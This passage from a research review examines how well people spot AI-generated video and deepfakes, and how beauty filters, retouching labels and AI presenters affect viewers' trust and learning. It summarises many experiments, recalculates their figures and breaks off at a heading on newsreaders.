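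The "fewer than 10%" are the 99 of 1,043 participants who got at least 15 of the 20 clips right. Twenty clips are too few for that score to show much about any one person's ability. Someone who is right 65% of the time in the long run would still score below 15 in about three tests out of four. If every participant had exactly average ability, about 8% would have reached 15 by luck, so the fact that 9.5% did adds little to what the average score shows.

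That average was 57.1%. Accuracy was higher for faces, hands and human actions, at 58–65%, and below chance for animals and architecture, at 45–47%. In DF26, averaging viewers' accuracy on the real clips with their accuracy on the clips that started from a real frame gives about 56%. The two tests therefore agree fairly well on similar material, although their headline results suggest different conclusions.

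The University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* is more encouraging, since its headline continues "but people outperform AI in detecting deepfake videos". It is based on an experiment in *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second videos from a collection published in 2020. In the fakes, software had altered only the face. The students caught 50% of the fakes and recognised 75% of the real videos, almost the same split as in DF26. Their d-prime was 0.67.

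The algorithms in the headline were two older detection programs, which scored 49% and 39%. The better one classified 86% of the real videos as fake. The researchers excluded programs trained on the same collection of videos to avoid giving them an unfair advantage. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well a purpose-built detector would do.

Shykula and colleagues ran nine newer programs on DF26 and scored each by how often it would rate a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives 50%. The programs had all been trained on an older collection of fakes, and they scored between 44% and 70%. People's d-prime of 0.77 corresponds to about 71% on this scale, so they roughly matched the best program. When the researchers retrained that program on clips from a single open-source generator, it scored 93% or more on clips from three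 of the four commercial generators. Whether people beat machines therefore depends largely on the machine's training data. Several programs also did well on the LTX clips that people could not spot, so those clips contain traces of their origin that people cannot see.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The preprint, *As good as chance*, puts average accuracy at 57.3% for video and 53.2% for images. The confidence interval for video runs from 47.8% to 66.6%. It includes 50%, so average accuracy was not significantly above chance, but the finding is weaker than the preprint's title suggests because the interval is equally compatible with people being right two-thirds of the time. The interval is wide partly because the experiments differ so much. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite one in which people caught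 71% of the fakes researchers had classed as easy and 25% of the very difficult ones.

The preprint also reports a 39% probability of detecting a deepfake and describes this as worse than chance. Whether it is depends on the false-alarm rate, as with DF26.

The following table gives the results of several experiments in the same terms. The d-prime values are calculated from the published percentages.

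| Experiment | Material | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Five-second clips of people, animals and places | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Silent clips of film, historical and natural scenes | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Ten-second face swaps | 50% | 25% | 0.67 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent five-second clips of people speaking | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 |
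| Groh and colleagues | Political speeches with sound and cloned voices | 72% | 14% | 1.66 |

Two further results fall within this range. In an experiment by Xue and colleagues, participants averaged 62.5% accuracy and a d-prime of 0.66. The generated clips came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged 16,038 generated and 1,812 real clips and could also answer "uncertain". They labelled 60.3% of the generated clips and 22.8% of the real clips as generated, which gives a d-prime of about 1.0.

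The age of the generator explains part of the spread in results. The same viewers, in the same sessions, did much worse on DF26 than on older kinds of fake. But the students in Florida did no better on face swaps from 2020 than the DF26 viewers did on clips from 2026, so the kind of fake and the choice of clips must also matter. In *Synthetic Realities*, viewers caught 79% of the clips generated from a picture but only 43% of those generated from text, the reverse of the usual pattern in DF26. That experiment used LTX Video for the picture-based clips and Google's more advanced Veo 3 for the text-based ones, so the difference may be due to the programs rather than the method.

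### What sound adds

Sound made the largest difference in the experiments by Groh and colleagues. In the first, 501 people judged whether 32 speeches by Trump and Biden were real. Half were fabricated, and each person got each speech in one of several forms. They were right 57% of the time with a transcript, 64% with silent video, 81% with sound alone and 86% with both sound and picture. Accuracy followed a similar order in a repeat with 41,313 visitors to a public website.

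These fakes used human impersonators, and viewers knew both presidents' voices well. When the researchers replaced the impersonators with a voice-cloning program in a later experiment, viewers caught 72% of the fakes, down from 83%. Viewers have even less to judge by when the speaker is a stranger, because they don't know how that person normally sounds. In *Real or Synthetic?*, Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) found that 36 observers were best at identifying generated clips when they could see the picture, and worst when they had only the sound. Unnatural body movement drew their attention more than flaws in texture did.

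Groh and colleagues also put actors' voices over genuine footage of the two presidents. Participants recognised that a voice was an actor's about 85% of the time from the sound alone, but only about 75% of the time when they also saw the footage. Moving lips that fit the words seem to make a false voice more believable.

Length probably matters too, because a generator has more chances to make a visible mistake in a longer clip. To take an invented figure, if each five-second stretch had a 30% chance of containing a mistake, a 30-second clip would have an 88% chance. Xue and colleagues cite earlier work in which detection varied with the length of the video. Scores from five-second tests may therefore understate how well viewers would do with a two-minute lesson or advertisement. They are a better guide to the short shots that make up many social media clips.

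The form of the question also affects the score. Klein and colleagues showed observers two clips and asked them to pick the synthetic one, which is easier than judging a single clip because viewers can compare the two. A viewer with a d-prime of 0.77 would be right about 71% of the time with two clips and 65% of the time with one. Feedback and other help also raise accuracy. In *As good as chance*, experiments that offered training, AI support or exaggerated flaws averaged 65.1%. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) put the figure for such experiments at 62.2% in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*

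### When nobody asks

Every score so far comes from people who knew that some of the videos might be fake, and knowing this changes how people watch. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people watching five-second clips. In the first half of the experiment, participants only had to describe what happened. In the second half, they had to decide whether each clip was AI-generated.

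One generated clip showed a burning stick bursting a balloon, while one stick on a nearby piece of apparatus turned into two. People who were simply watching looked at the balloon, while those trying to detect AI looked more at the apparatus. Across the generated clips, people moved their eyes further and rested them for less time in each place when trying to detect AI. Everyone did the two tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the difference. The clips showed no identifiable people, but a viewer absorbed in what a speaker is saying could plausibly miss an earring that changes shape.

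Groh and colleagues measured how often people suspect a deepfake when they aren't asked whether the video is fake. They showed 200 people speeches in various forms and asked only what came to mind after each one. Participants expressed suspicion about 32.4% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. In the earlier experiment, people who had to say whether each speech was fabricated caught 72% of fakes made in the same way. The difference is large enough to take seriously, even though the two experiments had different participants and some people may have had doubts they didn't write down.

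False alarms also fell, from 14% to 6%, so viewers were less suspicious of all the clips, not just the fakes. In the imaginary feed with 50 synthetic clips in every 1,000, these unprompted viewers would voice suspicion about 16 synthetic clips and 57 real ones. About one in five of their suspicions would be correct, a higher share than with DF26's rates, but they would say nothing about two-thirds of the synthetic clips.

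In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), Lovato and colleagues also waited to ask whether the person was real until participants had watched the videos and said how likeable they found them. Groh and colleagues report that participants were right 51% of the time. The videos came from the same collection as those in the Florida experiment, where students who knew what they were looking for were right 63% of the time.

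The most direct comparison uses a famous deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise by the visual effects artist Chris Ume. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed more than a thousand British adults a real interview with Cruise, so that everyone knew how he looked and sounded, and then five short videos. One group saw five real videos, and a second group saw four of those and the deepfake. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes, so the deepfake made no measurable difference.

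Younger people and those who already knew about deepfakes were more likely to report something odd, but they did so whether or not a deepfake was present, so they were no better at detecting one. In both groups, the video most often named as odd was real.

These results are bleaker than those of Groh and colleagues, whose unprompted viewers suspected fakes more often than real speeches. A specialist made the Cruise video and its content was neutral, whereas the fabricated speeches had cloned voices and sometimes showed a president saying surprising things. Groh and colleagues also asked for a comment after every item, while Lewis and colleagues asked only once, after five videos. Because the Cruise experiment used a single deepfake, it cannot show how often people overlook fakes in general, but it does show that a good one can pass without making viewers any more suspicious.

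A third group in the same experiment saw the same videos as the second, but was first warned that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% chose the one deepfake and nothing else. Another 33% chose a single real video, and 45% chose more than one video, so nearly four in five people mistook at least one real video of Cruise for a deepfake.

The 21.6% result is better than it sounds, because it required judging all five videos correctly. Someone who is right about each video 65% of the time would get all five right in only about 12% of attempts. Among people who chose just one video, 39% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The warning therefore let people use whatever ability they had, but it also led most of them to call a real video fake. The unwarned groups answered a different question, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much suspicion the warning added.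 It also doesn't show whether viewers who correctly identify a fake then disregard its message.

Confidence did not predict who did well after the warning. In Xue and colleagues' closer look at confidence, participants expected before the test to get 62% of the videos right on average, almost exactly their actual score, but they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high against other people. Those who were overconfident in their individual answers were also more inclined to call videos human-made and more willing to share them. The experiment can't establish what causes what, but someone who is confident in their judgment and inclined to call videos real has little reason to check one before sharing it.

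### Real people taken for AI

Mistaking real video for AI-generated video also does harm, because viewers may dismiss a teacher, witness or small business owner who films an ordinary video as AI-generated. In the DF26 experiment, viewers made this mistake with about one real clip in four. In *Synthetic Realities*, they made it with 36% of real clips and about half of the real nature scenes.

*Synthetic Realities* describes this as a general bias towards assuming videos are synthetic, but its own figures don't support that. Viewers called 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones AI-generated, so fewer than half of their answers were "AI". Xue and colleagues likewise found almost no bias either way. Viewers in these tests mistook many real videos for AI-generated ones mainly because they could not tell the two apart well, and guessing led to errors in both directions.

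Some genuine footage also looks artificial because software has altered it, as with the retouched YouTube Shorts. A viewer who calls such a clip AI has noticed the alteration but wrongly concluded that the whole clip was generated.

Watching AI-generated videos may make people doubt the videos they see next. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), a study from the MIT Media Lab, had 100 participants. Some first watched videos that were clearly disclosed as AI-generated, while the others watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched only human-made videos. The participants who had seen AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later ones were authentic and less confidence in their own judgments, and they felt less socially connected.

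The participants knew that the first videos were AI-generated, so their doubt must have come from seeing what the technology could do, or from being reminded of it. But an experiment with 100 people can reliably detect only fairly large effects, and this one relied on participants' own reports of how they felt. All of the later videos were genuine, so the results also cannot show whether participants had become better at spotting fakes or only more suspicious. Adding some AI videos to the second phase would distinguish these possibilities.

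Groh and colleagues' unprompted experiment included both real and fabricated speeches. Every participant also saw one crude deepfake, in which a man's face and glasses visibly change, either at the start or at the end. Seeing it first raised the rate of suspicion about real speeches by 6.3 percentage points, a large increase when the usual rate was 5–9%. It raised the rate for fabricated speeches by 7.4 points, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. One obvious fake seems to have made people more suspicious of both real and fabricated speeches. Lewis and colleagues cite a similar finding from an experiment by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, in which a general warning that deepfakes exist made people disbelieve the videos that followed, whether real or fake.

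As people learn that video can be faked, a person caught on camera can more plausibly claim that genuine footage is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend.

Lewis and colleagues use a simple model to help explain when such a denial could work. By Bayes' rule, the probability a viewer should assign to a clip being fake depends on what they believed beforehand and on how well they can tell fakes from real clips. If they can't tell them apart at all, watching the clip gives them no reason to change their initial belief.

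Suppose that a politician's denial persuades a supporter that a genuine clip is as likely to be fake as real, and that the clip looks real when the supporter watches it. In DF26, 76.0% of real clips and 47.4% of fakes looked real to viewers. Under this model, the supporter's estimate of the probability that the clip is fake therefore falls only from 50% to 0.474 / (0.474 + 0.760), or 38%. Viewers do better with sound and a familiar speaker. In Groh and colleagues' experiment with cloned voices, 86% of real speeches and 28% of fakes looked real, which would bring the probability down to 25%. A denial should thus be most effective for short, silent or poor-quality footage, and least effective for a long recording of a well-known voice.

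Viewers can also doubt a genuine recording because of what the person says. The real video that viewers in that experiment most often mistook for a fake was a hot-microphone recording of Barack Obama speaking with the Russian politician Dmitry Medvedev. Groh and colleagues note that people judge a speech partly by whether it matches what they expect the speaker to say. Damaging recordings often attract attention because they don't match, so viewers may be most inclined to doubt the footage that a politician has most reason to deny.

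That is an inference from one video, and none of these experiments included a denial. A direct test would show everyone the same genuine recording, then tell one group that the person in it calls it a deepfake, give a second group a different excuse, such as that the words were taken out of context, and tell a third group nothing more. Comparing the first two groups would help show whether mentioning AI adds anything to an ordinary denial.

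## Experiments and cases with beauty filters and automatic retouching

Genuine footage can also mislead viewers when software has changed the speaker's face. A person using a beauty filter is real and moved and spoke as the video shows, but viewers may draw wrong conclusions from the face they see. Someone watching a filtered woman recommend a night cream may think that she is 35 when she is 46, and that the cream gave her that skin. They may also judge her more intelligent and more honest than they would without the filter.

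That last inference is an example of the halo effect, the tendency to credit attractive people with virtues unrelated to their looks. Most experiments on it compare more attractive people with less attractive ones, so other differences between them could affect the results. With a filter, researchers can compare a person with a more attractive version of themselves.

### The same faces with and without a filter

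Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, ran photographs of 462 people of varied age, sex and ethnicity through a popular selfie app. Its filter smooths the skin and reshapes the eyes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips. The researchers had 2,748 adults, most in Britain or the United States, rate ten faces each on scales from 1 to 7. They did not tell participants that five of the ten were filtered, and nobody saw the same person twice.

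| Quality | Average without the filter | Average with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Sociability | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Happiness | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Intelligence | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The attractiveness figures are published, and the rest are calculated from the straight lines that Gulati and colleagues fitted to their data. All five increases were statistically significant. The filter made 96% of the faces more attractive and none less attractive. It also made people look almost six years younger on average, and middle-aged people 11 years younger.

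The increases in trustworthiness and intelligence ratings are about what the halo effect predicts. Among the unfiltered faces, each additional point of attractiveness was associated with 0.20 more points of trustworthiness. The filter added 1.44 points of attractiveness, so the predicted increase in trustworthiness is 0.29 points, and the calculated increase is 0.30. For intelligence, the predicted increase is 0.43 and the calculated increase is 0.46. Sociability and happiness ratings rose by about 0.7 points, more than the predicted 0.56, perhaps because the changes to the eyes and lips also made neutral faces look friendlier.

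The filter helped some people more than others. It did not significantly raise ratings of intelligence or trustworthiness for the 79 people who were already attractive. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to saturation, where extra beauty adds little to these impressions beyond a certain point. With only 79 faces, the experiment could have missed a small gain, but the same flattening appeared in the wider data.

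The paper also reports that men rated women as less intelligent with the filter than without it. This finding is weaker than the others because it comes from an analysis that rescaled the ratings of filtered and unfiltered faces separately, and the paper warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly. A more reliable comparison, based on each face's median rating, shows that the filter raised men's perceived intelligence more than women's.

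Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters might weaken the halo effect, because they raise the ratings of the least attractive people most and so narrow the gap between people. That would require nearly everyone to use a filter. If only some people do, the rest will appear beside faces that software has made 1.4 points more attractive.

The photographs were portraits with neutral expressions, and nobody asked the participants whether they suspected a filter. A video gives viewers more to judge by, including the person's voice and what they say.

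### Filtered actors asking for money

In *The Filtered Appeal*, Herring, Yang and Dainas (2024) tested filters on a one-minute video in which an art student asks for help replacing a broken laptop. A male and a female actor recorded the same script. The researchers used the app Meitu to prepare three versions of each actor's video, in which the speaker was meant to look low, medium or high in attractiveness. Each of the 860 participants watched one version twice, rated the speaker and the request, and said how much they would give.

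The filters barely changed how attractive people found the actors. The three versions of the woman scored 4.01, 3.97 and 4.10 on a seven-point scale, and the differences between the man's versions were not significant either. The experiment therefore can't show much about the effects of filters that do make a speaker more attractive.

The woman's results are also harder to interpret because all three of her versions were filtered. The researchers had designed her "low" version to look untrustworthy, with lowered eyebrows, smaller and closer-set eyes and a slightly downturned mouth. They chose it because people in a pilot test had found it the least attractive. In the main experiment, viewers rated it the most trustworthy of the three, at 4.58, compared with 4.01 for the medium version and 4.39 for the high one. They also found it the most natural. Herring and colleagues suggest that viewers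 may have trusted her plainer face because she looked like a real person.

Each extra point of trustworthiness viewers gave the man raised the odds that they would say they'd donate to him by about 30%. The link with his attractiveness was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. But viewers rated all three versions of him about equally trustworthy, so this doesn't show that a filter would have earned him more money. Having donated to similar causes before was a much better predictor, roughly tripling the odds for both actors.

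Men were less likely than women to donate to the female actor, mainly because of how they responded to her most heavily beautified version. Men rated that version 4.18 for trustworthiness and her "low" version 4.63, while women's trust in her did not differ significantly between versions. This is consistent with an earlier experiment by McGloin and Denes, in which men trusted a woman less when her dating photograph showed her with make-up, styled hair and soft lighting. Donations to the male actor did not differ by the viewer's gender. The donation experiment used only one woman and one man, so the difference could be due to something particular to these two actors.

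The paper concludes that the filters "mainly went undetected" because viewers did not rate the filtered videos as less natural. The man's scores fit this conclusion: 4.13 without a filter, 4.35 with a subtle one and 4.20 with a strong one. The woman's scores can't support it because nobody in the main experiment saw her unfiltered. Viewers can also find a face fairly natural and still suspect a filter, and the researchers don't report asking them directly whether they did.

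### Dating profiles

In online dating, a filter can make someone more attractive but less trusted. In *Swipe right?* (2023), Appel, Hutmacher and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses recorded in advance, on 241 single women aged 20 to 28. Each woman saw mock Tinder profiles of four men, two with the original photograph and two with a version beautified in FaceApp. No woman saw both versions of the same man.

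| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Original photograph | Filtered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attractiveness | 3.36 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.58 | 4.34 |
| Interest in dating him | 2.90 | 4.30 |

The filter thus made the men look much more attractive and slightly less trustworthy, and women were considerably more interested in dating them. Appel and colleagues estimated how much each change contributed to the overall 1.4-point increase in interest. Greater attractiveness added 1.73 points and lower trustworthiness subtracted 0.08. Factors they did not measure subtracted another 0.25 points; some women may have thought the men vain.

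The loss of trust therefore hardly affected whether women would swipe right. Swiping commits nobody to anything, so trust could matter more in higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to meet a stranger alone or lend him money. The experiment also used only four men, all white, and did not test how men respond to filtered photographs of women.

### What changes when viewers notice

Trustworthiness ratings rose by about 0.3 points in the experiment by Gulati and colleagues and fell by 0.24 in the one by Appel and colleagues. Both filters made people look more attractive, so the halo effect should have raised trust in both experiments.

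The results make sense if a filter can affect trust in two ways. When viewers don't notice it, they see a more attractive person and the halo effect applies. When they do notice, they also learn that the person has chosen to look different, and may take this as a sign of vanity or dishonesty. The average effect on trust then depends on how many people notice:

change in trust = halo gain − (share of viewers who notice × trust lost by noticing)

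As a hypothetical example, suppose the halo effect adds 0.3 points of trust and noticing the filter subtracts 1 point. The filter then raises average trust if fewer than 30% of viewers notice it and lowers it if more do. The same filter could therefore help one person and harm another, depending on how obvious it looks and how closely viewers examine the picture.

The way Appel and colleagues chose their pictures supports this explanation. In a pilot test, 42 women rated how edited each photograph looked. The researchers then dropped men whose filtered pictures looked barely or extremely enhanced, so the remaining filters were noticeable to some degree. People using dating apps also have reason to expect flattering pictures. Participants in Gulati and colleagues' experiment saw plain portraits from research collections, which gave them little reason to suspect a filter.

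However, the two experiments also differed in their participants, faces, apps and setting, and neither measured which participants noticed the filters. Women who edited their own photographs more often did not react significantly differently to the filtered profiles. This could mean that noticing mattered less than it seems, or that these women spot filters more easily but also mind them less. A better test would show the same faces with filters of different strengths, then ask participants what they had noticed, without prompting them beforehand.

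In an experiment by Bak, cited by Herring and colleagues, people still favoured attractive faces after being told that the photograph did not show the person they were evaluating. A viewer who notices a filter may likewise still find the person attractive, even while distrusting them for using it.

How people react to discovering a filter also depends on what they want from the person. *Gender and Culture Differences in Perception of Deceptive Video Filter Use* (Herring, Dedema and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 44 video filter users from China, India, South Korea, Spain and the United States. The researchers asked them how they would feel if they met someone they knew only from video chats and the person's face looked very different.

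Women most often supposed that the stranger lacked confidence, while men more often suspected dishonesty. Interviewees became less tolerant when asked to imagine the stranger as a potential romantic partner. The number who said they would cut off contact rose from 3 to 12, and 32 of the 44 said their reaction would differ at least slightly. Interviewees from India and the United States were the most judgmental, but these groups also included more men, so it's unclear whether culture or gender explains the difference.

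Herring and colleagues conclude that beauty filters do not strongly affect trust among young people who use them. The evidence is thin, because 27 of the 44 interviewees said nothing about trust when answering the first question. Of the 17 who did, 9 would not trust the stranger they imagined meeting, 7 would, and 1 had mixed feelings. All 44 used video filters themselves, which probably made them more lenient than other people. Someone who has spent months talking to a filtered face might also react more strongly than someone imagining a meeting.

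### Telling viewers about retouching

A label should make more viewers aware of retouching, and some countries, including Norway and France, require one on certain retouched advertisements. In *Illegally beautiful?*, Pfeuffer, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a label needs to explain. They showed 480 American adults an Instagram post in which an invented male or female influencer promoted an invented skincare brand. One group saw no label. The others saw a general notice that the picture was retouched, a notice naming the part of the body that had changed, or a detailed description of the changes. The picture stayed as similar as possible, so differences between the groups should come from what people were told.

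The general notice had no significant effect on trust. Naming the altered part lowered trust in the influencer by an estimated 0.35 points and in the brand by an estimated 0.44 points. The detailed description lowered trust in the brand by 0.32 points, but its 0.20-point effect on trust in the influencer was not quite significant.

The effects of the three labels did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not establish that more specific labels work better. Detail could plausibly help, because a notice that says only "retouched" leaves the viewer to guess whether someone has brightened the background or narrowed the influencer's waist.

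Labels may also fail to help people recognise retouching. According to a press release on EIN Presswire (2026), Meda Mucundorfeanu and Delia Balaban studied how 148 Romanian adolescents aged 15 to 18 responded to influencers' sponsored posts. A "Retouched Person" label did not significantly improve their ability to recognise edited pictures. Those who did recognise the editing tended to see it as an attempt to manipulate them, and they thought less of the brand.

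Suspicion therefore appears to have mattered more than the label. The announcement gives no effect sizes, and a modest benefit from the label could go undetected in a group of 148. The direction of cause is also uncertain, as it was in the experiment by Wegmann and colleagues. Adolescents who already disliked the advertisement may have been more likely to suspect editing.

These results suggest that an influencer who hides retouching may do better than one who discloses it, if few viewers notice the edit. A specific label can reduce trust, while an unlabelled edit reduces trust only among viewers who notice it.

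### False beliefs and body image

Lawmakers have often promoted retouching labels to protect viewers' body image, which is a different aim from correcting false beliefs about the person in the picture. A girl may know that an influencer's waist is digitally narrowed and still feel worse about her own. Another viewer may believe the waist is real but be unharmed because she doesn't compare herself to the influencer.

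A label helps with body image only if knowing about the retouching makes people compare themselves less. Pfeuffer and colleagues asked participants how much they had thought about their own appearance and how much they had compared their bodies with the influencer's. None of the labels had a significant direct effect on these comparisons.

They did find an indirect effect. The two more specific labels lowered trust, people with less trust took a less favourable view of the influencer's motives, and those people compared themselves slightly less. For the label naming the altered part, this chain reduced comparison by about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. However, the labels' estimated direct effects were increases in comparison of similar or larger size, though too uncertain to count as evidence of harm. The indirect effect therefore doesn't show that people who saw a label compared themselves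 less overall.

The chain also depends on an assumed order of events. The researchers assigned the labels at random but only measured trust and opinions about motives, so they can't be sure that one caused the other. The experiment also measured comparison after a single post, whereas the concern about body image is mostly with seeing such pictures every day for years.

A label could still protect someone who would otherwise buy a cream because of an influencer's retouched skin, even if it doesn't make her feel better about her own face.

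### When retouching makes a real person look AI-generated

The retouching of YouTube Shorts in 2025 made some people look artificial. This is almost the opposite effect to a successful beauty filter, which makes people look naturally attractive.

Rick Beato, who runs a music channel with more than five million subscribers, told the BBC that his hair looked strange in one of his videos and that, when he looked more closely, he almost seemed to be wearing make-up. His friend Rhett Shull, who also makes videos about music, found similar changes in his own Shorts and published a video about them that August. Other users had been posting examples since at least June, showing odd skin, warped ears and unnaturally sharp creases in clothing.

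Shull objected to the sharpening, but he objected more to how it made his video look AI-generated. He feared that this misrepresented him and would erode his audience's trust.

YouTube's creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, compared the retouching to what a modern smartphone does when it records a video, and said it used neither generative AI nor upscaling, which increases a video's resolution. That description of the software is accurate, but the distinction may make little difference to viewers, who see only the result. A viewer who treats smooth skin as a sign of an AI-generated face could mistake a real face that YouTube had smoothed for a generated one.

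Viewers may also blame a creator for retouching that the platform applied automatically. They are usually right to assume that a speaker who appears with a beauty filter wanted to look better, but that assumption is false when the retouching is automatic. If noticing a filter makes viewers trust a creator less, the creator could lose trust because of the platform's decision.

Reports of the Shorts case describe what happened to particular creators but don't measure what viewers believed. Beato and Shull know their own faces unusually well and knew how their videos should look. Most viewers had neither advantage, and nobody tested how many of them noticed the changes, thought the men were AI-generated or trusted them less. An experiment could show one group the original Shorts and another the retouched versions, then, before mentioning AI, ask both groups what they thought of the speaker.

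After the complaints, Ritchie said YouTube was working on a way for creators to opt out. Beato still supported the company and its experiments, but Shull mainly objected that YouTube had changed his work without asking him.

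## Experiments with AI presenters, teachers and influencers

An AI presenter can replace a speaker entirely, whereas a filter only changes the speaker's face. If researchers keep the script the same and leave the video unlabelled, any difference in how viewers react comes from what they see and hear, not from being told that the presenter is artificial.

### The same lesson with a synthetic face and voice

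Wegmann and colleagues used their lesson about viruses in three preregistered experiments. Only the third, which compared the original presenter with the synthetic one, used AI, but the first two help to explain its results.

In the first experiment, 333 people watched the opening 118 seconds of the lesson. Some saw it as filmed, while others saw it with "ghosting", a semi-transparent copy of the picture that drifted in and out of step with the original. Ghosting lowered the average rating of how easy the video was to process from 86.7 to 57.2 out of 100. It also lowered the average rating of the message's credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7, although the words were the same. The paper appears to have swapped the effect sizes for these two measures, but the averages show that ease of processing changed far more.

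In the second experiment, 355 people watched the full 447-second lesson either as filmed, with milder ghosting, with an echo on the voice, or with the sound one second late. None of these changes made the message significantly less credible. Ghosting and late sound made the presenter seem less vivid, with ratings of 4.65 and 4.62 out of 7, compared with 5.32 for the original.

In the third experiment, credibility fell significantly only when both the face and the voice were synthetic. It fell by 0.54 points, about half a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen viewer of the original would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the synthetic version about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. The effect on vividness was slightly larger and appeared even when the synthetic face was paired with the real voice. Viewers found the synthetic versions as easy to process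 as the original.

A likely cause of the loss of credibility is that viewers saw or heard something wrong. The software generated the face at only 256 by 256 pixels before the researchers pasted it into the recording, and 42% of those who saw the synthetic face with the real voice thought that someone had altered the video. In the first experiment, which involved no AI, 74% noticed the ghosting, and credibility also fell. People tend to believe information more readily when it is easy to take in, but that can't explain the loss of credibility, because the synthetic lesson was no harder to follow.

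Visible flaws may therefore reduce credibility whatever their source, so an avatar with fewer flaws than this one from 2023 might reduce it less or not at all. Avatars still have flaws, though. *Talking Slide Avatars* (Wu, 2026), a guide for teachers, recommends clips of 10 to 30 seconds, partly because animation errors are less visible at that length.

The loss in credibility may also be weaker evidence of disbelief than it seems. The credibility score averages how accurate, authentic and believable people found the message, so a viewer who thought the face looked fake could rate the message low on "authentic" and still accept every statement about measles.

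### Lecturers and dental advice

Experiments with more polished avatars have found little or no loss when viewers aren't told about the AI. Li, Barry and Cukurova (2024), in *Adult learners' recall and recognition performance and affective feedback*, worked with the avatar company Synthesia to remake a lesson on food hygiene. The AI instructor read the same text as the human one. The main experiment recruited 400 working adults, most of them in South Africa, and also included two groups who only read the text. The researchers did not disclose the AI instructor to participants, according to Media and Learning's *Do AI avatars teach as well as humans?*

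Half an hour after the lesson, viewers of the two videos did not differ significantly in how much they recognised or recalled. They also gave the two instructors similar ratings on 16 traits, including friendliness, honesty and cunning.

The memory results are weak evidence about whether replacing a human instructor with an avatar affects learning. The recognition test used yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50 out of 100, and all four groups averaged only 60 to 63. On the recall test, people who only read the text scored 56.7, almost the same as the 56.5 of those who watched the human instructor. If removing the instructor makes no difference to memory, replacing the instructor with an avatar is unlikely to make one either. The recall scores also don't rule out a real difference between the human and the avatar. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range from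 11 points in the human's favour to 3 in the avatar's.

For *Comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos*, Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues (2025) made avatars of four real teachers from one photograph of each, had ChatGPT write new scripts, and used image generators for the illustrations. Each of 447 people watched four short lessons on managing production, alternating between human and AI versions. They enjoyed the AI lessons slightly less, but the new scripts or pictures, rather than the avatars, could be the reason. Alternating between versions probably also helped people guess which teachers were artificial.

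Exam scores were almost identical, but the exam may not have measured learning very well. People who said they already knew the topics scored slightly worse, and the researchers excluded more than half of their recruits for incomplete answers or failed attention checks. In *Video Lectures With AI-Generated Instructors*, Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar Özhan report that undergraduates also engaged less with the AI lecturer but performed equally well.

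Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*. They asked 650 American adults to imagine having a dental implant. Participants then watched a real woman, a lifelike avatar or a cartoon avatar give identical aftercare instructions. Some of those who saw avatars also learned that the video was AI-generated, and the figures here exclude them.

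People said they were as likely to follow instructions from the lifelike avatar (an average of 6.53 out of 7) as from the real woman (6.52). The average for the cartoon was 6.27. People were also less willing to return to the same dentist after watching the cartoon (5.97) than after watching the real woman (6.48). The lifelike avatar's average of 6.32 was not significantly lower than the real woman's.

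| Experiment | Same script? | Test score, human and AI presenter | Opinion, human and AI presenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wegmann and colleagues, synthetic face and voice | Yes | No significant difference | Credibility: 6.18 and 5.64 out of 7 |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Recall: 56.5 and 52.3 out of 100 | No significant difference on 16 traits |
| Benadof and colleagues, lifelike avatar | Yes | 4.69 and 4.59 out of 5 | Would follow advice: 6.52 and 6.53 out of 7 |
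| Netland and colleagues | No | 1.24 and 1.23 out of 3 per lesson | Learning experience: 4.17 and 4.03 out of 5 |

Nearly everyone in the dental experiment said they would follow the instructions, so no presenter could have raised that share much. The operation was also imaginary, and real patients in pain may not do what participants said they would.

The choice of avatar can matter more than whether the presenter is an avatar. In a second experiment, with 256 people, women's intention to follow the instructions averaged 6.69 with a male avatar and 6.37 with a female one. That result was only borderline significant, but the gap is far larger than the 0.01 between the lifelike avatar and the real woman. When researchers compare only one human with one avatar, they can easily mistake a reaction to a particular face for a reaction to AI.

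Unlike a filmed lecturer, an AI lecturer may also offer videos tailored to students. Patterson, a co-author of a study of teaching videos, reports that students preferred these to generic videos of a human. He warns that novelty may have inflated this preference, and that preferring a video doesn't mean learning more from it.

### Newsreaders

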